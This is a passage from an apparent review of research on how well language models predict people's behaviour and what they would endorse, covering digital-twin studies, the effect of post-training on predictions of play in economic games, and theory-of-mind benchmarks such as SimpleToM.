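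The questions and experiments in that test were well known, so GPT-4.1 mini's training data may have included descriptions of them. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a given article or apply for a given job. They also tested how much the personal information improved the predictions. Accuracy again gives credit for near misses, and the correlation measures how well the twins reproduced the differences between people.

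| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, education and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

So giving the twins hundreds of answers barely improved their accuracy, though it did help rank people. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the twins are given only demographics, their predictions might be 3 and 3. If they are given all the answers, their predictions might be 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second pair correctly shows which person feels less in control.

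Peng and colleagues trace the weak results to five distortions. The twins vary less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They rely on demographic stereotypes, and they are less accurate for people with less education and income. They favour particular views, including trust in other people and in technology. Finally, they are too rational and too well informed.

The twins matched their humans' answers less well on questions where one answer was more respectable, and they under-reported the use of platforms such as Netflix and TikTok. A twin might well predict the behavior a person would endorse, such as going to bed on time, when that person actually stays up watching television.

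Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and also built twins on Centaur. None did better overall than GPT-4.1, the model they started with.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German survey that has run for 41 years, then tested the twins on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' studies. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions, because it is easier to fill in missing survey answers than to predict how someone will react to a new experiment.

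Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving little information about who differed from it. Newer models and fuller descriptions of people did not reliably fix this. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged but remove any information about individuals. An assistant needs that information to judge whether a particular user would regret a particular email.

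### Survey answers and games with real money

The clearest comparison of attitudes with behaviour is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and played economic games for real money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey and the games.

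In the original results, twins running on GPT-4o matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers. Participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again, so the twins' normalised accuracy was 0.85. For the games, the corrected correlation was only 0.66. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that in an interim version from 2026, survey accuracy was 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with other survey answers added, while the figure for games was still 0.66.

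Park and colleagues replaced these figures in November 2026 with results from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. In the table, the error on games is the average difference between the predicted and actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey figure for demographics comes from a subsample of 200 people.

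| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error on games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, demographics only | 61% | 0.27 |
| Claude, interview | 69% | 0.28 |
| Claude, interview and survey answers | 73% | 0.29 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75% | 0.24 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 80% | 0.21 |

On the survey, Claude's normalised accuracy is now a little over 0.9, and the fine-tuned version of Qwen, an open model, does slightly better. Knowing more about a person closed about 63% of the gap between the accuracy of a guess based on demographics and the consistency of the person's own answers, but it closed none of the gap on the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone, without using the interviews, would give an error of 0.28, about the same as Claude's. Qwen's error was lower, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone, so it had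 not learned to distinguish between players either.

The players' choices in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.90, so their behaviour was consistent enough to leave plenty for a model to predict.

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions like those that Peng and colleagues had found. Interviews and survey answers together reduced seven of them by 46% to 64%. The exception was excessive rationality in the games, where the simulated players still behaved too much like people trying to maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

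So the models did worse on behaviour than on stated attitudes, the opposite of the gap that the theory suggests.

### Why worse scores on behaviour do not settle the question

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. The original figures of 0.85 and 0.66 are not directly comparable, because the first is based on exact matches and the second on a correlation. On Toubia and colleagues' measure, which gives credit for near misses, the difference almost disappears. The model's error of 0.29 on the games becomes an accuracy of 0.71, and the participants' own error of 0.21 becomes 0.79. The normalised accuracy is therefore 0.71 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.90, which is close to the survey result. But predicting the average choice for everybody would score 0.91 on this measure, so a model can score well without predicting anything specific to the individual. Researchers who want to compare behaviour with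 endorsement will have to use the same measure for both and report what a model scores without any personal information.

The models also had more relevant information for the survey, because both the interviews they were given and the answers they had to predict were things people said. By Park and colleagues' count, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The interviews contained no comparable record of how people treat strangers when money is involved. Centaur, by contrast, was given people's earlier choices in the same experiment, and it predicted their next choices well. Whether behaviour looks harder to predict than opinion may depend mostly on which of the two the model was given.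 Park and colleagues propose adding observed behaviour, such as a record of someone's everyday computer use.

Survey answers are also poor evidence about endorsement. Many questions on the General Social Survey concern a person's circumstances, and the rest collect stated preferences, not reflective ones. A model that correctly predicts that a man will say he favours higher health spending may only have learned how people with his politics tend to answer, and may not be able to predict what he would favour after seeing the costs.

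When models mispredict what people do, their errors do not reliably lean towards what people would endorse either. In the dictator game, players earn the most by keeping everything. Participants in Twin-2K-500 gave away 39% on average, and most would presumably stand by that, so a digital twin that predicts a more selfish choice may be wrong about both what they do and what they would endorse. After Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, it went from predicting too little generosity to predicting too much.

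Some of the people who refused the vaccine might change their minds if someone pointed out that the flu was twice as deadly as the vaccine. In that case, the twins that accepted it would have failed to predict what those people chose but correctly predicted what they would endorse. Others might still refuse, because they would rather risk dying of an illness than of something they had chosen to take. Toubia and colleagues repeated the question three weeks later, and 44.8% of participants still refused, but nobody had been given a reason to reconsider. None of the benchmarks in this section pairs a person's choice with that same person's considered judgement of it.

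## How post-training changes what models predict

The digital twins in the previous section gave rational answers more often than the people they imitated. The twins ran on post-trained models, so this bias may come from post-training, in which raters reward answers they approve of. If so, post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do and perhaps better at predicting what people endorse, which would shrink the gap in accuracy between the two.

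### The same model before and after post-training

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 post-trained models with base models from the same developers. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game.

In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value every round. In the persuasion games, a seller who profited from every sale described a product, and over 20 rounds the buyer had to decide when to believe the seller. In the negotiation games, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price, and either could leave to deal with someone else. The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, each played for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better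 if neither betrays than if both do. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different options. The opponents were language models, though the players didn't know this for certain.

Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the transcript up to a decision, then read off the probability of each possible next word. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the other 0.10 on irrelevant words, its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. They then calculated the correlation between each model's predictions and the players' decisions, and counted the model with the higher correlation in each pair as the winner. They left out pairs in which either model put over a fifth of its probability on irrelevant words or both correlations were below 0.3.

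| Decisions to predict | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The 235 comparisons in repeated games are not independent, since 97 of them come from the Qwen family. But base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families. Their lead also grew with model size. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest. In the matrix games, the difference was much smaller, rising from 0.04 to 0.11.

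Base models had received the transcript as plain text and post-trained models had received it in a chat layout, so the format might have caused the difference. But base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both models in a pair received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat layout, which the base models had never trained on. Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording for bargaining and negotiation, for example by describing the player as selfish or emotional. Across ten versions, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

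### Where post-training helps

The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. Shapira and colleagues used 2,416 matrix games played only once, with about 93,000 human decisions, and post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1. Post-trained models also won by 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent.

A similar reversal appears within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, post-trained models won 61 to 32. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though those margins could be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

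Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training creates a normative bias, which improves predictions when people behave as theory recommends and worsens them when people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges. This mixed effect is evidence against general damage to the models, which should have made their predictions worse everywhere. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with that equilibrium than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28).

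They explain the bias with a standard result about training on rewards. In the ideal case, such training changes the probability of each response like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

Here *r* is the reward for the response, and a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its base version. As a hypothetical example, suppose players who have just been betrayed retaliate 60% of the time and cooperate 40% of the time, and a base model predicts these rates exactly. If the reward multiplies the weight on cooperation by six, the weights become 0.6 and 2.4, so the post-trained model predicts cooperation 80% of the time. Now suppose 90% of players cooperate on their first move, but the base model predicts only 70%. The same change gives weights of 0.3 and 4.2, or 93% cooperation, which is closer to the actual 90%.

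This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Raters score a chatbot's own replies, not its forecasts of how a stranger will bargain, so what the model learns from those scores would have to carry over to its forecasts. A correlation also doesn't show whether a model predicts that people will be kinder than they are. And "normative" can mean either rational or fair here. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, which is rational in the textbook sense but not what most raters would call fair.

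Base models may also be better at continuing a pattern. A player who has rejected three offers will probably reject a fourth, and a model trained only to continue text may predict this more readily than one trained to be helpful. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play matters. Conversation provides some evidence for this simpler explanation, because a person's next message usually has no approved version. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on real dialogue. The base models predicted people's messages about as well as their own output, while the tuned models predicted people's messages much less well than their own. Kang and colleagues argue that many reported failures of "language models" to imitate people are effects of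 post-training.

The benefit on lotteries also seems to conflict with the Psych-201 results. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every area of psychology they examined, most of all in reasoning and language. The average drop was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning. But it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while base models kept improving.

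Shapira and colleagues compared predictions with the share of people who chose each lottery, and their models saw no earlier choices. Binz and colleagues instead scored the probability that models gave each person's next response, given everything that person had already done in the session. That score penalizes overconfidence more than a correlation does. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models' single best guess was also right less often.

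### Assuming that people are rational

Choices between gambles show one form of the bias more directly. Many people take $4 for certain over a 50% chance of $10, even though the gamble is worth $5 on average. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models from 2024 could predict what people had chosen in 9,831 problems of this kind. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the option worth more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices.

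Reasoning still raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61. So a model can get better at predicting people and still overestimate how rational they are, which is probably also true of the post-trained models that did best at predicting lottery choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

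People make a similar assumption about each other. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For instance, taking that sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a formula that assumes the chooser is rational. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the participants' at 0.97, and at 0.87 in a version with electric shocks instead of sweets.

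Liu and colleagues conclude that models match how people expect others to act, rather than how people act. This may help explain why the bias survives post-training, since a rater who also expects people to be sensible won't notice it. But all five models were post-trained, so the experiment can't show which stage of training caused the bias. Liu and colleagues also point to the training text as a possible cause, because writers and editors have removed mistakes from much of it.

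The problem persists in models that reason by default. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which covers several model families, found that without explicit instructions these models consistently favour the largest expected gain. The bias depends on the task, though. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave models a person's demographic details and the conversation leading up to a decision. The models' predictions reproduced people's attachment to the status quo and their sensitivity to wording. Models in the GPT-4 family reproduced both biases better than GPT-5.

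### What AI judges prefer and what users vote for

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, a test outside the laboratory, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

When four language models judged real answers, their rankings barely correlated with users' votes. The average correlation ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude. A small program that scored each answer's logic, emotion and style reached 0.36.

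Zhang and colleagues also asked models to write answers aimed at each of the four levels. To make an answer more engaging, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real answers with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing tended to get more votes, while those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. A program trained on the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (0.95) but failed to rank real ones (−0.07).

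This looks like a model confusing what people ought to like with what they do like, but people sometimes do prefer AI-written answers. When 100 annotators compared them with matched human ones, they preferred the AI's answer in 60% of comparisons, even though they thought it more human-written in only 7%. So the kind of answer models rate highly may suit someone choosing between two answers side by side, as raters do during post-training, better than someone scrolling through a website.

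Neither measure shows what a reader would endorse on reflection. An early answer can get more votes than a better one posted later, and people vote for jokes they would never rely on. The annotators decided on the spot which answer they would "like or endorse", and a well-organised answer can seem convincing until the reader checks it.

### General approval and personal endorsement

Models are good at predicting what people approve of in general. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various acts are in different situations, such as laughing during a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 98% of participants.

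The comparison favours the models because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own ratings. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about endorsement. A participant who rates crying on a bus as perfectly fine is far from the average but isn't wrong about her own view. Strimling and colleagues treat the ratings more as reports of a shared norm than of personal preference.

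*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's moral judgements well when nearly everyone agreed, but less well when people disagreed. In the most divided dilemmas, the share of GPT models' own judgements on each side differed from the share of people's by about 34 percentage points. Models can also misjudge what people approve of. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), they predicted that bystanders would punish and gossip about rule-breakers more than people said they would.

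An invented example shows why these distinctions matter for the gap. Suppose 100 people let another episode play at midnight, and on reflection 70 of them would rather have stopped. A model predicts that all 100 will stop and that all 100 would endorse stopping. It scores 0% on behaviour and 70% on endorsement, a gap of −70 points before any correction for consistency. It has learned nothing about any of these people and can't identify the 30 who would endorse their choice. If 70 would endorse their choice instead, the same model scores 0% on behaviour and only 30% on endorsement.

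The same can happen in bargaining, when a model expects someone to accept an insulting offer that she rejects and would still reject after a week's thought. Shapira and colleagues describe models as predicting behaviour that people "endorse", but they didn't ask any of the players what they thought of their own decisions. Their results show that post-training makes models less accurate at predicting behaviour in repeated games. The gap between accuracy on behaviour and accuracy on endorsement shrinks only if accuracy on endorsement falls by less, and none of these experiments measured that.

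Training on many raters' pooled judgements also teaches a model the common view more readily than exceptions to it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) instead prompts a model with one evaluator's past judgements and the reasons that evaluator gave. This is closer to what predicting endorsement requires, although the judgements are still immediate.

### Missing knowledge or a default

If a post-trained model still contains the information it needs to predict real behaviour, a better question might bring it out. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, and asked whether it is right to report it, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always said that reporting is right, but predicted that people would report crimes much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative.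 The models' own decisions matched their judgments of what is right. So the models do distinguish what is right from what people usually do when the question specifies which is meant, though the study did not compare their predictions with what witnesses actually do.

Asking a model for the whole distribution of answers also improves its predictions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as various people. When they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. When they pooled the simulated answers, 46% would have had to change to match the real survey. This error fell to 22% when they asked GPT-4o how the public's answers would divide. One family of open models had more difficulty producing varied answers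 after each stage of post-training.

That suggests the model retains the information but doesn't use it by default. But information about how a population divides isn't enough to predict which side a given person is on. Better prompt wording also helped little in repeated games. When Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, base models still beat post-trained ones by 105 to 3.

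Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, looked inside a model for the source of a related bias. In their scenario, a doctor reports a colleague for billing fraud. Current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rate the doctor as more concerned for others and less eager to harm the colleague than human participants do. Wu and Shi trained a *probe* for an open model, Gemma 4 12B. The probe is a simple program that measures how strongly a motive is present in the model's internal activity. They put the probe's readings and the model's answers on one scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state its opposite.

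When the doctor reported the fraud to the clinic or the authorities, concern for others measured less than 0.1 internally but nearly 0.8 in the model's answers. The wish to harm was weak in both, so the answers weren't leaving out a suspicion of malice that was present internally. In a similar story, people asked to explain a whistleblower's behaviour in their own words mentioned malice in 8% to 16% of answers, while Gemma mentioned it in at most 1%. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, Gemma mentioned malice in 55% to 93% of answers.

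So Gemma can infer malice but needs more reason to do so than people do. Post-training may not have caused this difference, because the internal signal was no stronger in the base version. The human answer isn't necessarily right either, since the whistleblower is fictional and the participants may have been too cynical.

Further training on human behaviour corrects a model's predictions more thoroughly than a new prompt does, as Centaur's success with unfamiliar experiments suggested. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduced Chiron, a language model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour. Its training and test data together covered 1.4 million decisions, and it predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28% better than leading general models. Kang and colleagues avoid retraining by having a base model write several possible replies and a post-trained model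 choose the most fitting one. This pairing gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their tests.

These remedies are all meant to improve predictions of what people do or say. If they work, a model will better predict that someone will reject the offer or watch the next episode, but it may be no better at predicting whether that person would endorse the choice. Correcting the normative bias could therefore widen the behaviour–endorsement gap.

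## Theory-of-mind tests

To predict what someone would do or endorse, a model has to work out what that person knows and wants. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to infer people's beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to predict behaviour. They first tested it in chimpanzees and young children, and researchers now give similar tests to language models. These tests are a useful check on the early steps of predicting what someone would endorse, but hardly any of them test that prediction itself.

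### One story, three questions

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ask three questions about a story in which Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The can has mouldy crisps in it. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable? The right answers are that she isn't aware of the mould, she will pay, and paying is reasonable.

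The first question tests *explicit* theory of mind, the ability to identify a mental state. The other two test *applied* theory of mind, the ability to use that mental state to predict or judge what someone does. The story leaves out that Mary "doesn't notice" the mould, since that would give the answer away. The model has to infer it from the fact that a Pringles can is opaque.

Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 stories like this one, on topics such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked phones. They kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted. The first results came out in 2024, and the current version adds later models, up to GPT-5. Every question has two options, so guessing scores 50%.

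| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Large models nearly always identify what the character doesn't know, but GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all score at least 30 points lower when predicting what she will do. Models that reason before answering don't reliably avoid this drop. o1-preview's score drops only about 12 points, but the later o1's drops 40. People who answered the same questions about 50 of the stories were much more consistent.

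Before accepting a story, checkers confirmed that the "wrong" action was what the character would probably do if she knew the hidden fact. So a model that predicts Mary will report the mould is wrong about what she will do but right about what she would choose with better information, which is close to what she would endorse on the informed-preference account. Some of the digital twins that accepted the vaccine may have made the same kind of mistake. Mistakes like the one about Mary are weak evidence that models can predict endorsement, because hardly anybody wants mouldy crisps and a model can predict that without knowing anything about her.

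### What prompting recovers

Gu and colleagues gave three models various kinds of help. Each cell below shows accuracy at predicting behaviour, then accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
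| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Instruction to think about who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Both of the last two | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

Telling a model to think harder helps much less than telling it what to consider. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour's main concern would be safety and predicted a call to animal control. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

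A reminder gives the model an answer, but it also hints that awareness is relevant. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. On 200 SimpleToM stories, Jev predicted behaviour correctly 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80.5% with the question about awareness but no answer, and to 88.5% with the question and Jev's own answer. It was 75.5% even with the opposite of Jev's answer, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the hint.

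Their experiment also shows a weakness in the benchmark. The character is always unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". A model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score on awareness without understanding any of the stories. When Chung and colleagues replaced all of Jev's answers to that question with "no", none of its predictions changed.

The third question has a similar problem, because the right answer is always that the character acted reasonably. A model that tends to disapprove of anything involving mould or snakes will score far below 50%, whatever it has inferred about what the character knows. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of this question, and the three models still never scored above 30%. The wording therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores, but a general tendency to disapprove still could.

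### Whether the gap persists

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, give the difference a formal definition:

explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

One study tested three fairly small open models for a gap between their accuracy on questions about mental states and their accuracy on applied questions. On SimpleToM, where the study counted both behaviour and reasonableness questions as applied, all three models had a large gap.

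| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 21.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% | 71.9 points |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% | 63.6 points |

However, individual scores depend heavily on the method. The same Qwen model scored only 23.4% on reasonableness in Gu and colleagues' test. Gu and colleagues asked models to name an option, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. These different methods may explain much of the difference in scores.

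The gap also depends on the benchmark. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows two characters' changing states of mind through five scenes, it ranged from −7.3 to 13.7. These small gaps mostly reflect poor scores on both kinds of question. The "applied" questions also differ. One from OpenToM asks whether, from a character's point of view, a basket has become less full, which isn't a prediction about anybody's behaviour.

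Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. Models may lack the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to an action, or they may have it and fail to use it. A reminder about awareness raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a few steps of extra training before each question raised it to 69.7%, so at least some of the failure can be corrected. But showing Llama one answered example raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% while lowering its accuracy on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. GPT-oss stayed below 50% on reasonableness with every kind of help. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether a real limit on reasoning remains, and whether the gap exists in the largest models.

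Chung and colleagues report results for two newer models on part of SimpleToM. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 87.2% on the awareness questions and 31.0% on the applied questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90.2% and 55.4%. Neither is among the strongest current models, and both answered with little or no reasoning, so these figures may understate what the best models can do.

The pattern was reversed on another benchmark, BigToM, where Luna scored 92.0% on predicting actions and 65.0% on beliefs. BigToM's stories tend to state explicitly what a character sees or fails to notice. Models seem to do worst when they have to infer that a character's knowledge matters.

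### Inferring what someone wants

To predict what Mary would endorse, a model must know what she is unaware of and also infer her desires. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* tests whether a model can infer desires, using two scenarios that look different but have the same logic.

In the first scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either one, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits. If he believes the box holds only apples and still walks to the basket, he presumably dislikes apples. In the second, he is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. If he believes the first is a pure action film and waits for the second, he presumably dislikes action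 films.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on every combination of contents, beliefs and tastes, then checked whether its answers in one scenario predicted its answers in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of answers matched perfectly.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Jason's beliefs | 0.78 |
| His next action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
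| His desires | 0.18 |

They also tested consistency within each scenario. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that walk given that he dislikes apples. It was not reliably consistent in either scenario.

GPT-4o's inferences about what someone wants depended heavily on whether the story was about fruit or films. If that holds more generally, a model might infer a person's tastes correctly from their shopping but not from similar evidence in their viewing history. This would make its predictions of both behaviour and endorsement less accurate, since both depend on what the person wants.

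The result may exaggerate the weakness. The two scenarios are equivalent only if, as the researchers assume, Jason will avoid the extra steps or waiting unless the nearer option contains nothing he likes. Someone could reasonably think that people are fussier about films than about fruit, or that a 90-minute wait is a much bigger burden than 50 steps. People's inferences might not carry over perfectly between the scenarios either, and the study doesn't report a human score for comparison. It also tested only one model, a May 2024 version.

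Newer models do well on many questions about desires, but those questions are often easier. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task. The models averaged about 95% on a task about people with several desires, but only about 60% on one adapted from an experiment in which toddlers had to grasp that an adult liked a food the toddlers disliked. The 60% average includes some weak models from 2023, one of which scored 5%. In Chung and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 76.2% on goals, desires and intentions, compared with 63.5% on beliefs. These scores measure how often a model is right about separate stories. They don't measure whether its inferences would carry over from one subject to another, such as from fruit to films.

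Some questions in OpenToM come closer to testing approval. In one story, Amir likes scarves, and he watches Diego, who dislikes them, move a scarf into a donation bin. The model has to decide whether Amir's attitude to the move is positive, neutral or negative. Saxena and colleagues' three models got between 35% and 47% of such questions right, when guessing would get about 33%. The models are small, and the questions concern a character's immediate reaction to somebody else's action, but the scores suggest that telling a model what a character likes isn't always enough for it to infer what the character approves of.

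### Reasonable to an observer, endorsed by the character

Most of these tests concern what characters know or believe. Of the 11,117 questions that Chung and colleagues collected from nine benchmarks, about 59% concern knowledge or beliefs, and only about 12% concern goals, desires or intentions. Recent work has kept this focus. *OmniToM* (2026) tests how well models represent characters' beliefs, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs.

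Gu and colleagues have good reason to use false beliefs. If Mary knew everything the reader knows, a model could predict her behaviour from the facts alone, and the test wouldn't show whether it had accounted for her point of view. But people who know all the relevant facts can still act against what they would endorse, as the woman watching television at midnight may do. A model could track what they know perfectly and still fail to predict this.

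SimpleToM's question about reasonableness doesn't fill this gap, because it calls for an observer's judgment rather than the person's own. Mary's purchase was reasonable given what she knew, but she would not have made it with full information. An observer might also think it reasonable for the woman to watch one more episode after a hard day, even though she wishes she had gone to bed.

No published test appears to separate a character's impulse from what the character wants to want. *ToMBench* (2024) has the category that sounds closest, contradictions between desires and actions. However, people can act against a desire because they are polite or short of money, so a model could explain such a contradiction without deciding which of two conflicting desires the person endorses. The simulated diner who gives in to donuts is a closer match, but Evans and colleagues designed that test for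 their own inference program.

Stories would also be a limited way to test endorsement. Mary has no opinion about the crisps except what a writer gives her, so someone else has to decide what she would endorse. A model that scored well would have learned what writers and checkers think such a person would want, which may differ from what a real shopper would say.

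## Experiments that infer values from choices and words

A model that works for a real person usually has only partial information about them, such as a record of their choices and perhaps a few sentences in which they describe what they want. Several recent experiments test how much a model can learn about someone's values from these two sources. Most score the model on predicting the person's next choice, so they provide only indirect evidence about what the person would endorse.

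### A value and a surface feature that always go together

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model learns from a person's choices. Suppose, as in the paper's example, someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when this means a longer wait, and all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that learns the person's wish for explanations will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learns only the specialty will recommend family doctors even if they hardly talk.

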